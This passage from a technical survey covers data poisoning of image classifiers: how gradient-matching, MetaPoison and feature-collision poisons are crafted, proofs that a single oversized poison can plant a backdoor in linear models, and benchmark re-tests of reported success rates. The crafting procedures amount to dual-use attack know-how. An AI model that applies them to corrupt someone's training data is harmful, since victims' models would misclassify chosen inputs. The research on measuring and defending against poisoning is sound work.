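If the attacker could add the target image $x_t$ to the training data under the base class's label $b$, it would contribute the gradient $a=\nabla_w\ell(x_t,b;w)$. A clean-label attacker can instead alter correctly labelled images of the base class until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. For poisons $x_i+\delta_i$ with labels $b$, the attacker minimises

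$$B(\delta)=1-\frac{a\cdot g}{\|a\|\,\|g\|},\qquad g=\sum_i\nabla_w\ell(x_i+\delta_i,b;w)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The weights $w$ stay fixed throughout. Unlike the feature-collision objective, this one depends on the weights in every layer.

To see why this lowers the attacker's loss, consider one training step, in which the weights move by $-\eta\nabla L$. For a small step, the attacker's loss $A$ changes by about

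$$-\eta\,\nabla A\cdot\nabla L$$

The attacker's loss falls whenever the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the training loss is less than 90 degrees. The victim then lowers the attacker's loss by lowering the training loss.

Suppose a network has two weights. At the current weights, the attacker's gradient is (3, 4), and the gradients of the clean images in a batch add up to (1, −1). An unaltered base image contributes (0.04, −0.03), and the attacker changes this to (0.04, 0.03). This raises the cosine between one poison's gradient and the attacker's from 0 to 0.96. The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

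| Images in the batch | Total gradient | Product with (3, 4) | Change in the attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | (1, −1) | −1 | +0.10 |
| Clean images and ten unaltered base images | (1.4, −1.3) | −1 | +0.10 |
| Clean images and one poison | (1.04, −0.97) | −0.76 | +0.076 |
| Clean images and ten poisons | (1.4, −0.7) | +1.4 | −0.14 |

The gradient from one poison is as well aligned as the gradient from ten, but it is too small to outweigh the gradient from the clean images. Each poison adds 0.24 to the product, so the attacker needs at least five poisons to make the product positive.

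*Witches' Brew* proves that the attacker's loss keeps falling during training, and its gradient shrinks to zero, if the gradient of the full training loss stays within a fixed angle of less than 90 degrees of the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough. (The theorem's statement inverts one ratio in the formula for the permitted step size, but the proof has it right.) The theorem needs the gradient of all the training data to be aligned at nearly every step, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at one set of weights. A gradient of zero also does not guarantee that the target has changed class.

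To test whether the attack works in the way the theorem allows, the researchers recorded the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradients of the training batches while a ResNet-18 was training. The average cosine was positive throughout training when the data contained poisons. With clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training was moving the network away from the wrong label.

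The attacker chooses images of the base class and adds small random changes, then takes 250 steps to lower $B$, trimming the changes to the pixel limit after each step. The attacker restarts this procedure eight times from new random changes and keeps the set with the lowest $B$. Each step also applies a random shift, crop or flip to the poisons, to imitate the victim's data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without these transformations succeeded every time when the victim did not augment its data but only 32.5% of the time when it did. Including them raised the second rate to 91%.

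### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16, with ten random targets and eight victim networks for each target. Attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded about 90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by roughly 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers used other objectives in the same procedure, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 3.75%. On a six-layer network with a pixel limit of 32, their success rates rose to 52.5% and 78.75%, compared with 86.25% for gradient matching. Feature-based attacks can therefore work on networks trained from scratch if the network is shallow and the changes are large.

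The pixel limit and the choice of substitute network considerably affect the success rate. With a pixel limit of 8 and 100 targets, poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on other ResNet-18 networks, but 8% of the time on VGG11. Crafting them on six substitutes, two of each design under attack, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%.

Attacking several images at once was much harder. With 500 poisons in total, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With five targets and 2,500 poisons, which is still 500 per target, the rate was only 44%. The targets were unrelated images, so their gradients presumably pointed in different directions. These results are further evidence that a clean-label attack on a whole class would be difficult.

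ImageNet has over a million training images, and MetaPoison would have needed an estimated 500 GPU-days to poison it. Gradient matching took under four GPU-hours, using a publicly available network. With a budget of 0.05% and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded against eight of ten ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, each with a different target. This 80% success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

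The budget is also large relative to a single class. *MetaPoison* notes that each class in a dataset of 1,000 equally common classes makes up only 0.1% of the data. Gradient matching takes all its poisons from the base class, so a budget of 0.05% of ImageNet means altering about half the images in that class, or more than 500 photographs. The 0.1% budget used in several other tests means altering nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons are a tenth of the class. An attacker who posts images on the web and waits for them to be collected would find it hard to supply half of a class's images.

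The attack can work even if the victim collects only some of the poisons. When the researchers removed a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data before training, the attack still worked in all five runs, and when they removed 70%, it worked in three of five. Random removal keeps the poisons' share of the base class the same, so the test does not show whether the attack would work if the victim also collected many more clean images of that class from other sources.

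They also tried Cloud AutoML, with a budget of 0.1% and a pixel limit of 32, which allows more visible changes. The target was a photograph of an otter and the base class was Labrador retriever. "Labrador retriever" was among the model's top five labels in all five runs but came first in only one.

### Why training from scratch takes more poisons

One poison can be enough with a frozen feature extractor because the poison keeps the target's features throughout training. A network that trains every layer can learn to recognise the poison as an ordinary picture of its labelled class, at which point the poison's loss and gradient are close to zero. The poison then affects the target only through its earlier updates to the network, which the clean images counteract. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, a batch of 128 images contains one or two on average, whereas a single poison would appear in only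 one of the 391 batches in each pass. Each victim network also starts from random weights that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker needs enough varied poisons for some to work on any given run.

Knowing a network's starting weights seems to greatly reduce the number of poisons an attacker needs, even when no layer is frozen. When victims fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network whose weights the attacker knew, MetaPoison reached a success rate of 100% with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Each poison had a faint overlay of the target. Shafahi and colleagues had needed 50 poisons for a rate of about 60% in that setting. Against networks trained from scratch, MetaPoison needed 500 poisons to reach 40–90%.

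The *MetaPoison* preprint describes how the features change during a successful attack with 50 poisons. The classes start mixed together and separate during training, but the target image gradually moves from its own class to the base class. The researchers suggest that the poisons have taken on so many of the target's features that the network can no longer tell them apart. In the fine-tuning experiment, though, the poisons did not lie near the target in feature space, so the attack does not depend on feature collision.

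### How the methods compare

The table sets out what each method needs and what it costs.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What each update of the poisons requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality conditions | The training data, and a model trained to an exact minimum | Solving a system of linear equations | Time grows with the cube of the number of weights if done directly |
| Back-gradient optimisation | The training data or a substitute set, and training steps that can be reversed | A shortened training run, forwards and backwards | Time grows with the number of training steps |
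| MetaPoison | A substitute training set and 24 partly trained networks | Two training steps on each network | About 6 GPU-hours for 500 CIFAR-10 poisons |
| Gradient matching | One trained network and the images to be altered | The poisons' gradient, and its derivative with respect to their pixels | Under 4 GPU-hours for ImageNet |

*Witches' Brew* puts MetaPoison's computation at nearly 8,900 passes through the training data, and that of its own method, gradient matching, at about one. The second figure is low, because with eight restarts of 250 steps and 500 poisons, the attacker processes a million images if every step covers all the poisons, or 20 passes through CIFAR-10. Gradient matching would still need several hundred times less computation than MetaPoison.

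Gradient matching is still used as a standard attack, for example in *SAGE* and in the tests by Xu and colleagues. This suggests that no later method has clearly replaced it, although researchers often choose an attack because it is well known.

The researchers who reported these success rates also designed the attacks, tuned them and chose the tests, so the rates are good evidence that an attack can work but poor evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. *Witches' Brew* took some precautions, such as tuning its CIFAR-10 attack on one set of random targets and reporting results on another. But when it tested MetaPoison, that attack succeeded in 35% of attempts on a small convolutional network and 42.5% on ResNet-18, compared with the 40–90% first reported. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the lower rates, because all five *MetaPoison* authors also worked on *Witches'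 Brew*. The new tests used random pairs of classes, victim networks trained with data augmentation, and a pixel limit without the colour shift for which MetaPoison had been tuned.

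## Proofs about how few poisons are enough

Some proofs show that a few poisons, or even one, can defeat a particular way of training a linear model. Others concern how many poisons would defeat any training method, including the best possible defence.

### Cancelling the gradient

The simplest proof assumes an omniscient attacker, who knows all the other training data. Training a linear model ends at the weights where the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. An attacker who wants the weights to be $w$ can therefore add up the clean examples' gradients at $w$ and supply one example whose gradient cancels the sum.

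Hoang (2024) proves in *The poison of dimensionality* that, for least-squares regression, an attacker can produce any gradient $g$ with a single example. The model predicts a number $w\cdot x$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, so the gradient of one example with respect to $w$ is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. This equals $g$ when the attacker chooses $x=g$ and $y=w\cdot g-1$.

Suppose a model has one weight and three clean examples, each with $x=1$ and $y=1$, so that training gives a weight of 1. The attacker wants a weight of −1. At that weight, each clean example has a gradient of −2, so the poison needs a gradient of +6 to cancel them. The formula gives $x=6$ and $y=-7$, and training on all four examples gives a weight of −1.

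This poison is six times as large as a clean example. Hoang notes that limits on the inputs, such as the valid range of pixel values, rule out this construction. In regression, the labels must also be limited, because an input of 1 with a label of −7 gives the same gradient. Peinemann and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 result on distributed learning, which shows that someone who controls one term of a sum and knows the others can set the sum to any value.

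Hoang shows that replacing the average gradient with the geometric median may not prevent poisoning in high dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, and no single example can dominate it. The attacker draws ordinary-looking random inputs and labels them as the model they want would, so the poisons' gradients are zero at that model's weights. The clean gradients point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel out, so the median is zero there too. With $D$ weights and $H$ clean examples, about $13H/\sqrt{D}$ poisons are enough, or 1% of the clean data for a model with 1.7 million weights.

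However, the theorem assumes that clean inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which images are not. It also requires at least $6272\,D\ln D$ clean examples, or about 150 billion for a model of that size. Hoang gives another version for smaller datasets, but with a million clean examples it needs at least about two million poisons.

### One poison without knowledge of the training data

Peinemann and colleagues first published their proof in August 2025 and have since extended it from linear models to some neural networks. Their attacker knows no individual training example. For a linear classifier, the attacker needs to know only the training method, the number of training examples $N$, the largest length $R$ of a clean input, a limit $B$ on the size of the classifier's scores, and the constant $C$ in the training loss

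$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{(x,y)}\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example when its score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

The attacker picks a random direction and places the poison $x_p$ at a distance $r$ along it, with the label +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean example has absolute value below some small number $\tau$.

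To see why one poison is enough, suppose that training has ended but the poison's score is still below 1. The poison then contributes to the gradient, and its contribution along its own direction has strength $Cr^2$. The clean examples can oppose it with a combined strength of at most $CN\tau Rr$, and the penalty on large weights adds at most 1. If $r$ is large enough for $Cr^2$ to exceed that total, the gradient is not zero, so training cannot have ended there. Solving for $r$ gives

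$$r>\tfrac12\left(N\tau R+\sqrt{N^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\right)$$

At test time the attacker adds the patch $B\,x_p$ to an input. The clean input's score is at least $-B$ and the patch adds at least $B$, so the total is never negative and the classifier predicts +1.

The required length can be far greater than that of any clean example. With $N=1{,}000$, $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and $C=1$, the poison must be just over 100 times as long as the longest clean example. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers each, $\tau$ must be about 0.094 to keep the chance of failure near 1%, and the poison must then be about 4,700 times as long as the longest image vector.

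These lengths come from a worst case in which every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible. In practice, much of that effect cancels out, and the attack worked with far shorter poisons. On Spambase, a set of about 2,000 training emails described by 57 numbers each, neither the poison nor the patch was longer than the largest clean example. On CIFAR-10, with a neural network trained to tell vehicles from animals, the poison was again no longer than the largest clean image, but the patch was about four times as long. A patch of that size would probably push many pixels outside their valid range.

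Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a victim could detect the attack. The poison is random noise with a label attached, so it isn't clean-label, and a reviewer would have good reason to remove it.

The attack is much easier if the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component. Then $\tau$ is zero and any length above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned linear model gives every clean input the same prediction as the clean model.

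Pixels that are black in every clean image provide such a direction. Suppose $C=1$ and the classifier's scores stay between −5 and 5. The attacker could submit an image that is black except for 26 of these pixels, which are set to a fifth of full brightness. As a vector, this image has a length of about 1.02. The patch then sets the same 26 pixels to full brightness, so the poison and the patched images all have valid pixel values.

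The theorem covers a backdoor, so the attacker must be able to add the patch at test time. The same steps also give a condition for an unaltered target image when the victim trains a final layer of this kind on frozen features. Let the poison have exactly the target's features $\phi_t$, and let $\phi_i$ be the features of the clean images. The target is certain to receive the poison's label if

$$C\|\phi_t\|^2>1+C\sum_i|\phi_i\cdot\phi_t|$$

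This condition is hard to meet with hundreds of clean images because many extractors produce only non-negative features, which makes the features of different images overlap. One poison was still enough in the dog-and-fish experiment, so the condition is sufficient for an attack but not necessary.

### A minimum budget for chosen weights

Hoang claims that one example can also cancel the gradient in logistic regression, but this conflicts with a theorem in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). Hoang's proof treats two inputs of different lengths as if they had the same score, and a direct check supports the theorem.

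In logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, where $t=y\,w\cdot x$. Lu and colleagues take the product of the wanted weights $w$ with each example's gradient, which is

$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

This is never less than about −0.278, however large the input. In least-squares regression the same product has no lower limit, which is why one poison can be enough there. Let $G$ be the average gradient of the clean data at $w$. For all the gradients to cancel, the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples must be at least

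$$\frac{w\cdot G}{0.278}$$

or about 3.6 times $w\cdot G$. If $w\cdot G$ is negative, any budget will do. For two classes and unrestricted inputs, Lu and colleagues prove that a budget above the threshold is also sufficient.

The threshold applies to a single set of weights, and an attacker usually has many harmful sets to choose from. Suppose a classifier has one weight and 100 clean examples, each with $x=1$ and the label +1. Any negative weight misclassifies all of them. For four negative weights, the table shows the fewest poisons that produce each one and how large those poisons must be.

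| Weight the attacker wants | Poisons needed | Size of each poison (clean example = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263 | 1.2 |
| −0.1 | 19 | 11 |
| −0.01 | 2 | 82 |
| −0.001 | 1 | 106 |

One poison is enough if it can be 106 times as large as a clean example and the attacker accepts a classifier that is only barely wrong. The theorem is therefore consistent with the one-poison backdoor, which also relies on a large poison and leaves most of the weights unspecified.

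Lu and colleagues tested the threshold by choosing harmful weights and then crafting poisons to cancel the clean gradient at those weights. On a toy dataset of four repeated points, accuracy fell from 100% to zero once the budget reached the threshold. On MNIST, the chosen weights lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 70.9 percentage points, and the threshold from the two-class formula was 115% of the clean data. Yet poisons equal to only 10% of the clean data lowered accuracy by 63.8 points. The threshold proved for ten classes is about a quarter as high as the two-class one, still well above 10%. An attacker with too few poisons to reach the chosen weights may therefore still cause most of the accuracy loss.

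Many of these poisons lay outside the normal range of the data. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to the range of the clean images, the loss shrank from 63.8 points to 26.8. The experiments also measured overall accuracy, but the formula applies to any chosen weights, including weights that misclassify one target image. Xu and colleagues use it to rank targets by difficulty.

### Limits on every training method

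The one-poison proofs concern standard training methods, and a more careful method might resist the same poisons. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the best possible method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given test image correctly, an attacker can defeat any method trained on $N$ examples by poisoning about $N/n$ of them. This estimate holds up to a constant factor that the conjecture does not specify. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them, which most attackers in the experiments could not do.

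Informally, $n$ examples drawn at random from such a dataset would usually include at least one poison. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the easiest, a perfect feature extractor has sorted the images into $k$ clusters, one for each class, and the training method only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. It needs about $k$ clean examples to have a good chance of seeing one from the target's cluster.

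The attacker can defeat the method by finding the label it is least likely to give the target, which has probability at most $1/k$, and swapping that label with the correct one throughout the training data. Wang and colleagues assume that swapping two labels in the data also swaps their probabilities in the prediction, so the correct label then has probability at most $1/k$. The swap changes about $2N/k$ labels, which is proportional to $N/n$, as conjectured.

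The hardest setting has $m$ possible images whose labels are unrelated, so the method can only memorise the labels. The method needs about $m$ examples, and the attacker only has to change the roughly $N/m$ copies of the target image. In the third setting, the images of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. When a target is almost equally close to two centres, the method needs more clean examples to classify it correctly, and the attacker needs fewer poisons to get it misclassified.

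The first setting helps to explain the results in transfer learning. Dogs and fish form well-separated clusters in a good feature space, so a few clean examples should be enough to tell them apart. If so, the conjecture implies that some method can withstand many poisons. For example, a rule that gave each cluster its majority label would ignore one mislabelled point among 900 fish. The final layer in the dog-and-fish experiment fitted the poison's label too, which is a weakness of the training method, not the task. The conjecture also implies that certain voting defences are within a constant factor of the best possible.

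The conjecture may exaggerate the danger of attacks on many images at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that different test images may require different poisons, so one set may not work for all of them. This fits the gradient matching experiments, where the success rate per target fell when the attacker added targets.

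Learning theorists have proved related limits without relying on the conjecture. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021, according to Wang and colleagues, that a defence is possible if the number of poisons grows more slowly than the training set, so that their share shrinks towards zero. Hanneke and colleagues obtained a more precise result in 2022, which *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) summarises and extends. The 2022 result depends on the VC dimension $d$ of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier with a constant term, $d$ is the number of features plus one.

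If some classifier in the family labels everything correctly, and the attacker controls a share $\eta$ of the training data, the best achievable error rate is proportional to $d\eta$. An error here is a test image that the attacker could get misclassified by choosing poisons for that image. In the dog-and-fish experiment, $d$ was about 2,049 and one poison made up 1/1,801 of the data, so $d\eta$ was about 1.1 and the result offers no useful protection. With a million training images and one poison, $d\eta$ would be about 0.002, which means an error rate of 0.2% up to a constant factor. But this is the rate for the best method on the hardest data, and ordinary training of a final layer may do worse.

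Chornomaz and colleagues drop the assumption that a perfect classifier exists. The error rate then exceeds that of the family's best classifier by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For one poison in a million images, this excess is about 4.5 percentage points, up to a constant factor. The training method must make some random choices to achieve this error rate, because Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker with a small budget can push the error rate of any deterministic method close to 100%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can see the random choices.

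### The fewest label changes for a given dataset

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how many poisons are enough for a particular dataset and target when the attacker can change only labels and knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target the attacker's label. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, relabeling two 0s as 4s was enough for one target, a picture of a 0.

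Gupta and colleagues prove that computing this number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, into a question about label changes.

They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the dataset into parts, find the exact minimum for each part, and add the results. The sum cannot exceed the true minimum, because any classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. For the upper bound, they use a modified training procedure to search for a suitable classifier, then count the labels it would change. Across 15 datasets, the average robustness was as low as 3% of the labels.

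The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists. After the two digits were relabelled, other linear classifiers might also fit the training data but still label the target a 0, and the victim's training could produce one of those. A low number therefore suggests that the dataset may be vulnerable, but doesn't prove that an attack with that many changes would succeed.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to deep networks

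For linear models, the proofs show that one poison can be enough under standard training if the poison's size is unrestricted. Peinemann and colleagues extend their result to networks with several layers, but only under conditions that few image classifiers meet. The network must be very wide, its weights must stay close to their random starting values, and it must have no constant terms. Without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the attacker can add such a large multiple of the poison that the original image has little effect on the output. The theorem proves only that the network learns the poison's label at some point during training, and the proof for the trigger assumes that the network still gives that label at the end.

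The minimum budget is also less informative for deep networks. Lu and colleagues prove that it is necessary but not that it is sufficient, and a zero gradient does not guarantee that a deep network's training will end at the chosen weights. On CIFAR-10, they chose weights that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 21.7 points. The estimated threshold for those weights was 129% of the clean data, but poisons equal to only 3% lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

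The conjecture applies to any type of model, but using it requires knowing how many clean examples the best possible method would need for a particular photograph, and nobody knows that number for real images. None of these theorems determines how many clean-label poisons with changes too small to notice are needed to make a normally trained deep network misclassify an unaltered image.

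## Re-tests of attacks under common conditions

Two studies have tested several of these attacks under shared conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark to compare attacks, and Xu and colleagues used attacks from that benchmark to test how much success depends on the target image.

### Changing one condition at a time

The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used different limits on pixel changes, different networks and different pairs of classes. Neither team used data augmentation, and both trained the victim models with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that adapts the step size for each weight. Most developers of image classifiers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead.

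Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting. The feature collision test used 50 watermarked poisons and a small AlexNet with every layer retrained. The Convex Polytope test used five poisons among 500 images and a ResNet-18 with a frozen extractor. They made 100 attempts per attack, each with a random target image, a random base class and one of ten trained networks. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

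| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, reproduced | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised pixels and data augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Normalised pixels and data augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Pixel limit of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pretrained on other images (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Victim with a different design from the substitute | 4% | 16% |
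| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

They conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. The table supports this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when only the optimiser changed from Adam to SGD. (The paper's main text gives 19.09% instead of 12%.) Feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, but the difference could be due to chance. Its success rate fell because of augmentation and normalisation.

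Feature collision's 92% success rate also depended on image changes that a reviewer would notice. When changes were limited to 8/255, the rate fell to 7%. Convex Polytope's original poisons were also visibly noisy, but its success rate fell by only 8 percentage points under the same limit, so most of that noise was unnecessary.

The last row of the table matters to an attacker who does not have the exact photograph that the victim will classify. Mirroring a photograph changes it less than retaking it would, yet mirroring more than halved Convex Polytope's success rate and nearly eliminated feature collision's.

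The choice of classes mattered less than the paper suggests. With the original class pairs, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time and Convex Polytope 83%, both lower than with random pairs, so the original classes were not unusually easy.

Training-set size had opposite effects on the two attacks. With poisons fixed at 1% of the training set, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

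### The benchmark

The benchmark requires each poison to stay within 8/255 of its base image and gives every attack the same randomly drawn targets and base images. In the transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a final layer on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisons. The attacker has a ResNet-18. The victim uses that same network in the white-box version and a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 in the black-box version. In the test of training from scratch, the attacker controls 500 of the 50,000 images, and the victims are a ResNet-18, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. All victims train with SGD and data augmentation.

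The tests on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, allow 250 poisons. For transfer learning, the extractor learns from half the classes and the final layer from the other half.

| Test | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor, white-box | 22% | 33% | 85% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor, black-box | 7% | 7% | 8.5% | Not tested |
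| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Tiny ImageNet, frozen extractor, white-box | 49% | 14% | 100% | Not tested |
| Tiny ImageNet, frozen extractor, black-box | 2% | 1% | 10.5% | Not tested |
| Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% | 32% |

A few of these figures are uncertain. For the first row, the paper's appendix gives 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope. For feature collision on Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports 2%, but the results page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain gives 32%.

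Even with a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, 25 feature-collision poisons succeeded only 22% of the time, far below the 100% for a single poison in the dog-and-fish experiment. The poisons likely could not get close enough to the target's features within the pixel limit, or stopped matching them when training shifted and flipped the images. The final layer was probably not the cause, because on clean data it learned to label 99.98% of its 2,500 training images correctly. Convex Polytope had still worked when only the pixel limit was tightened or only the pretraining data was unfamiliar, so augmentation and SGD probably account for most of the drop in its success rate to 33%.

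Bullseye Polytope's advantage over other attacks nearly disappears when the attacker does not know the network. Aghakhani and colleagues, who designed it, call this improvement modest. On CIFAR-10, the difference between success rates of 8.5% and 7% is too small to distinguish from chance.

Bullseye Polytope's 100% success rate on Tiny ImageNet reflects a larger poison budget relative to the class. All the poisons come from the base class, which has 500 training images, so the 250 poisons make up half of it, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 tests. Bullseye Polytope also beat gradient matching on Tiny ImageNet in training from scratch, but each rate comes from only 25 attempts and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

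Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even a tenth of a class a large share for an attacker to poison. They searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each website. The most common website supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class.

The benchmark also included tests with larger budgets. When the attacker crafted 250 poisons on several network designs at once, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time in the black-box test and Convex Polytope 37%. This reverses the ranking Zhu and colleagues reported, but making 250 poisons requires altering every training image of the base class. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, which shares three authors with the benchmark, cites the results as evidence that many attacks are less effective than claimed, even when the attacker knows the network.

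### How much success varies between target images

The benchmark draws its targets at random and reports their average success rate. *MetaPoison* had already noted that success rates differ between target images of the same class, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Not All Samples Are Equal*. They presented the first version of the paper as a way for developers to find vulnerable images. In the September 2026 revision, which has a new title, they argue that average success rates are misleading.

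In a test on aeroplane images with a poison budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight training runs for 58.67% of the pairings of image and base class, and about half the time on average for the rest. Eight runs give only a rough estimate for any one pairing, since a pairing with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all eight 43% of the time.

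The average is also well above the benchmark's 45% for gradient matching on the same network design, dataset and budget. Xu and colleagues trained the victim networks for 40 passes instead of 200, which may have helped the attacker, and a looser pixel limit would have helped too. The choice of class does not explain the gap, because aeroplanes were the hardest class to attack in their tests.

### Predicting which images are easy to poison

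Xu and colleagues wanted to identify easy and hard targets without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is based on how consistently clean networks classify an image during training. For a target $x_t$ with correct label $y_t$, they train $M$ networks from different random weights for $N$ passes each and check the prediction after every pass:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big)$$

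An image's score is the share of checks in which it received its correct label. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 passes, or 4,000 checks per image. Two networks and five passes would give ten checks. An aeroplane labelled correctly in nine of them would score 0.9, while one labelled an aeroplane four times, a bird five times and a ship once would score 0.4. Xu and colleagues expect the second image to be easier to poison because its label is already unstable.

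A related measure, the dominant prediction score, uses the most frequently predicted label instead of the correct one, so it works on unlabelled images. The second aeroplane would score 0.5, with "bird" as its most frequently predicted label.

Neither score depends on the class the attacker wants. Poisoning distance does. It is the length of the shortest single training step that would give the target the attacker's label $b$, starting from clean weights $w_c$:

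$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=b\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\ell(x_t,b;w_c)$$

For example, take a two-class linear classifier with weights (−3, 1), where a positive score means the base class and the loss is cross-entropy. A target with features (1, 0) scores −3, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) scores −1. A step of size $\eta$ raises the first score by $0.95\eta$ and the second by $0.73\eta$. The poisoning distances are therefore about 3.15 and 1.37, so the second target should be easier to poison.

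Xu and colleagues also use the weights from this step to compute the minimum budget from Lu and colleagues' theorem. All nine poisoning distances for a CIFAR-10 image take 1.3 seconds to compute, and all nine budgets take about 30 seconds.

### How well the predictions work

The test of the first measure used the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each CIFAR-10 class. Each was attacked with gradient matching towards all nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack, for a total of 72,000 runs. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 93.83% of the time on the least. The gap was smaller for cats and dogs, which were easy to poison in both groups.

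Clean networks already misclassify some of the low-scoring images, so part of the 93.83% may not be due to the attack. One car had a score of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never recognised it. A further test shows that these misclassifications don't fully explain the result. Among aeroplanes that the clean network labelled correctly with over 98% confidence, attacks towards "bird" succeeded 90.5% of the time on images with lower scores (0.92 on average) and 46.8% of the time on images with the highest scores. The final confidence was nearly the same in both groups, so it would not have predicted the difference.

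The measure predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for these extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation between the score and the attack's success rate was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope, accounting for about 2% and 26% of the variation respectively.

Xu and colleagues ran two tests with different budgets. One used dogs as targets, and the other used the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest.

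| Poisons among 50,000 images | Dogs, high score | Dogs, low score | Ten highest scores | Ten lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% | – | 70.0% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% | – | 97.5% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% | – | 97.5% |
| 375 (0.75%) | 96.3% | 100% | – | 95.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| 750 (1.5%) | – | – | 70.0% | – |
| 1,000 (2%) | – | – | 77.5% | – |
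| 1,500 (3%) | – | – | 71.3% | – |
| 2,500 (5%) | – | – | 72.5% | – |

For dogs, the two groups differ clearly only at budgets of 0.5% or less. For the hardest images, multiplying the budget by five raised the success rate by less than 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes largely from the image itself. Gradient matching may also be limited, since another attack might make better use of 2,500 poisons.

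On VGG-13, a different network design, gradient matching succeeded against high-scoring images 9.4% of the time with one base class and 21.9% with another. It succeeded every time against low-scoring images. These rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each group had only four images, with eight training runs per image.

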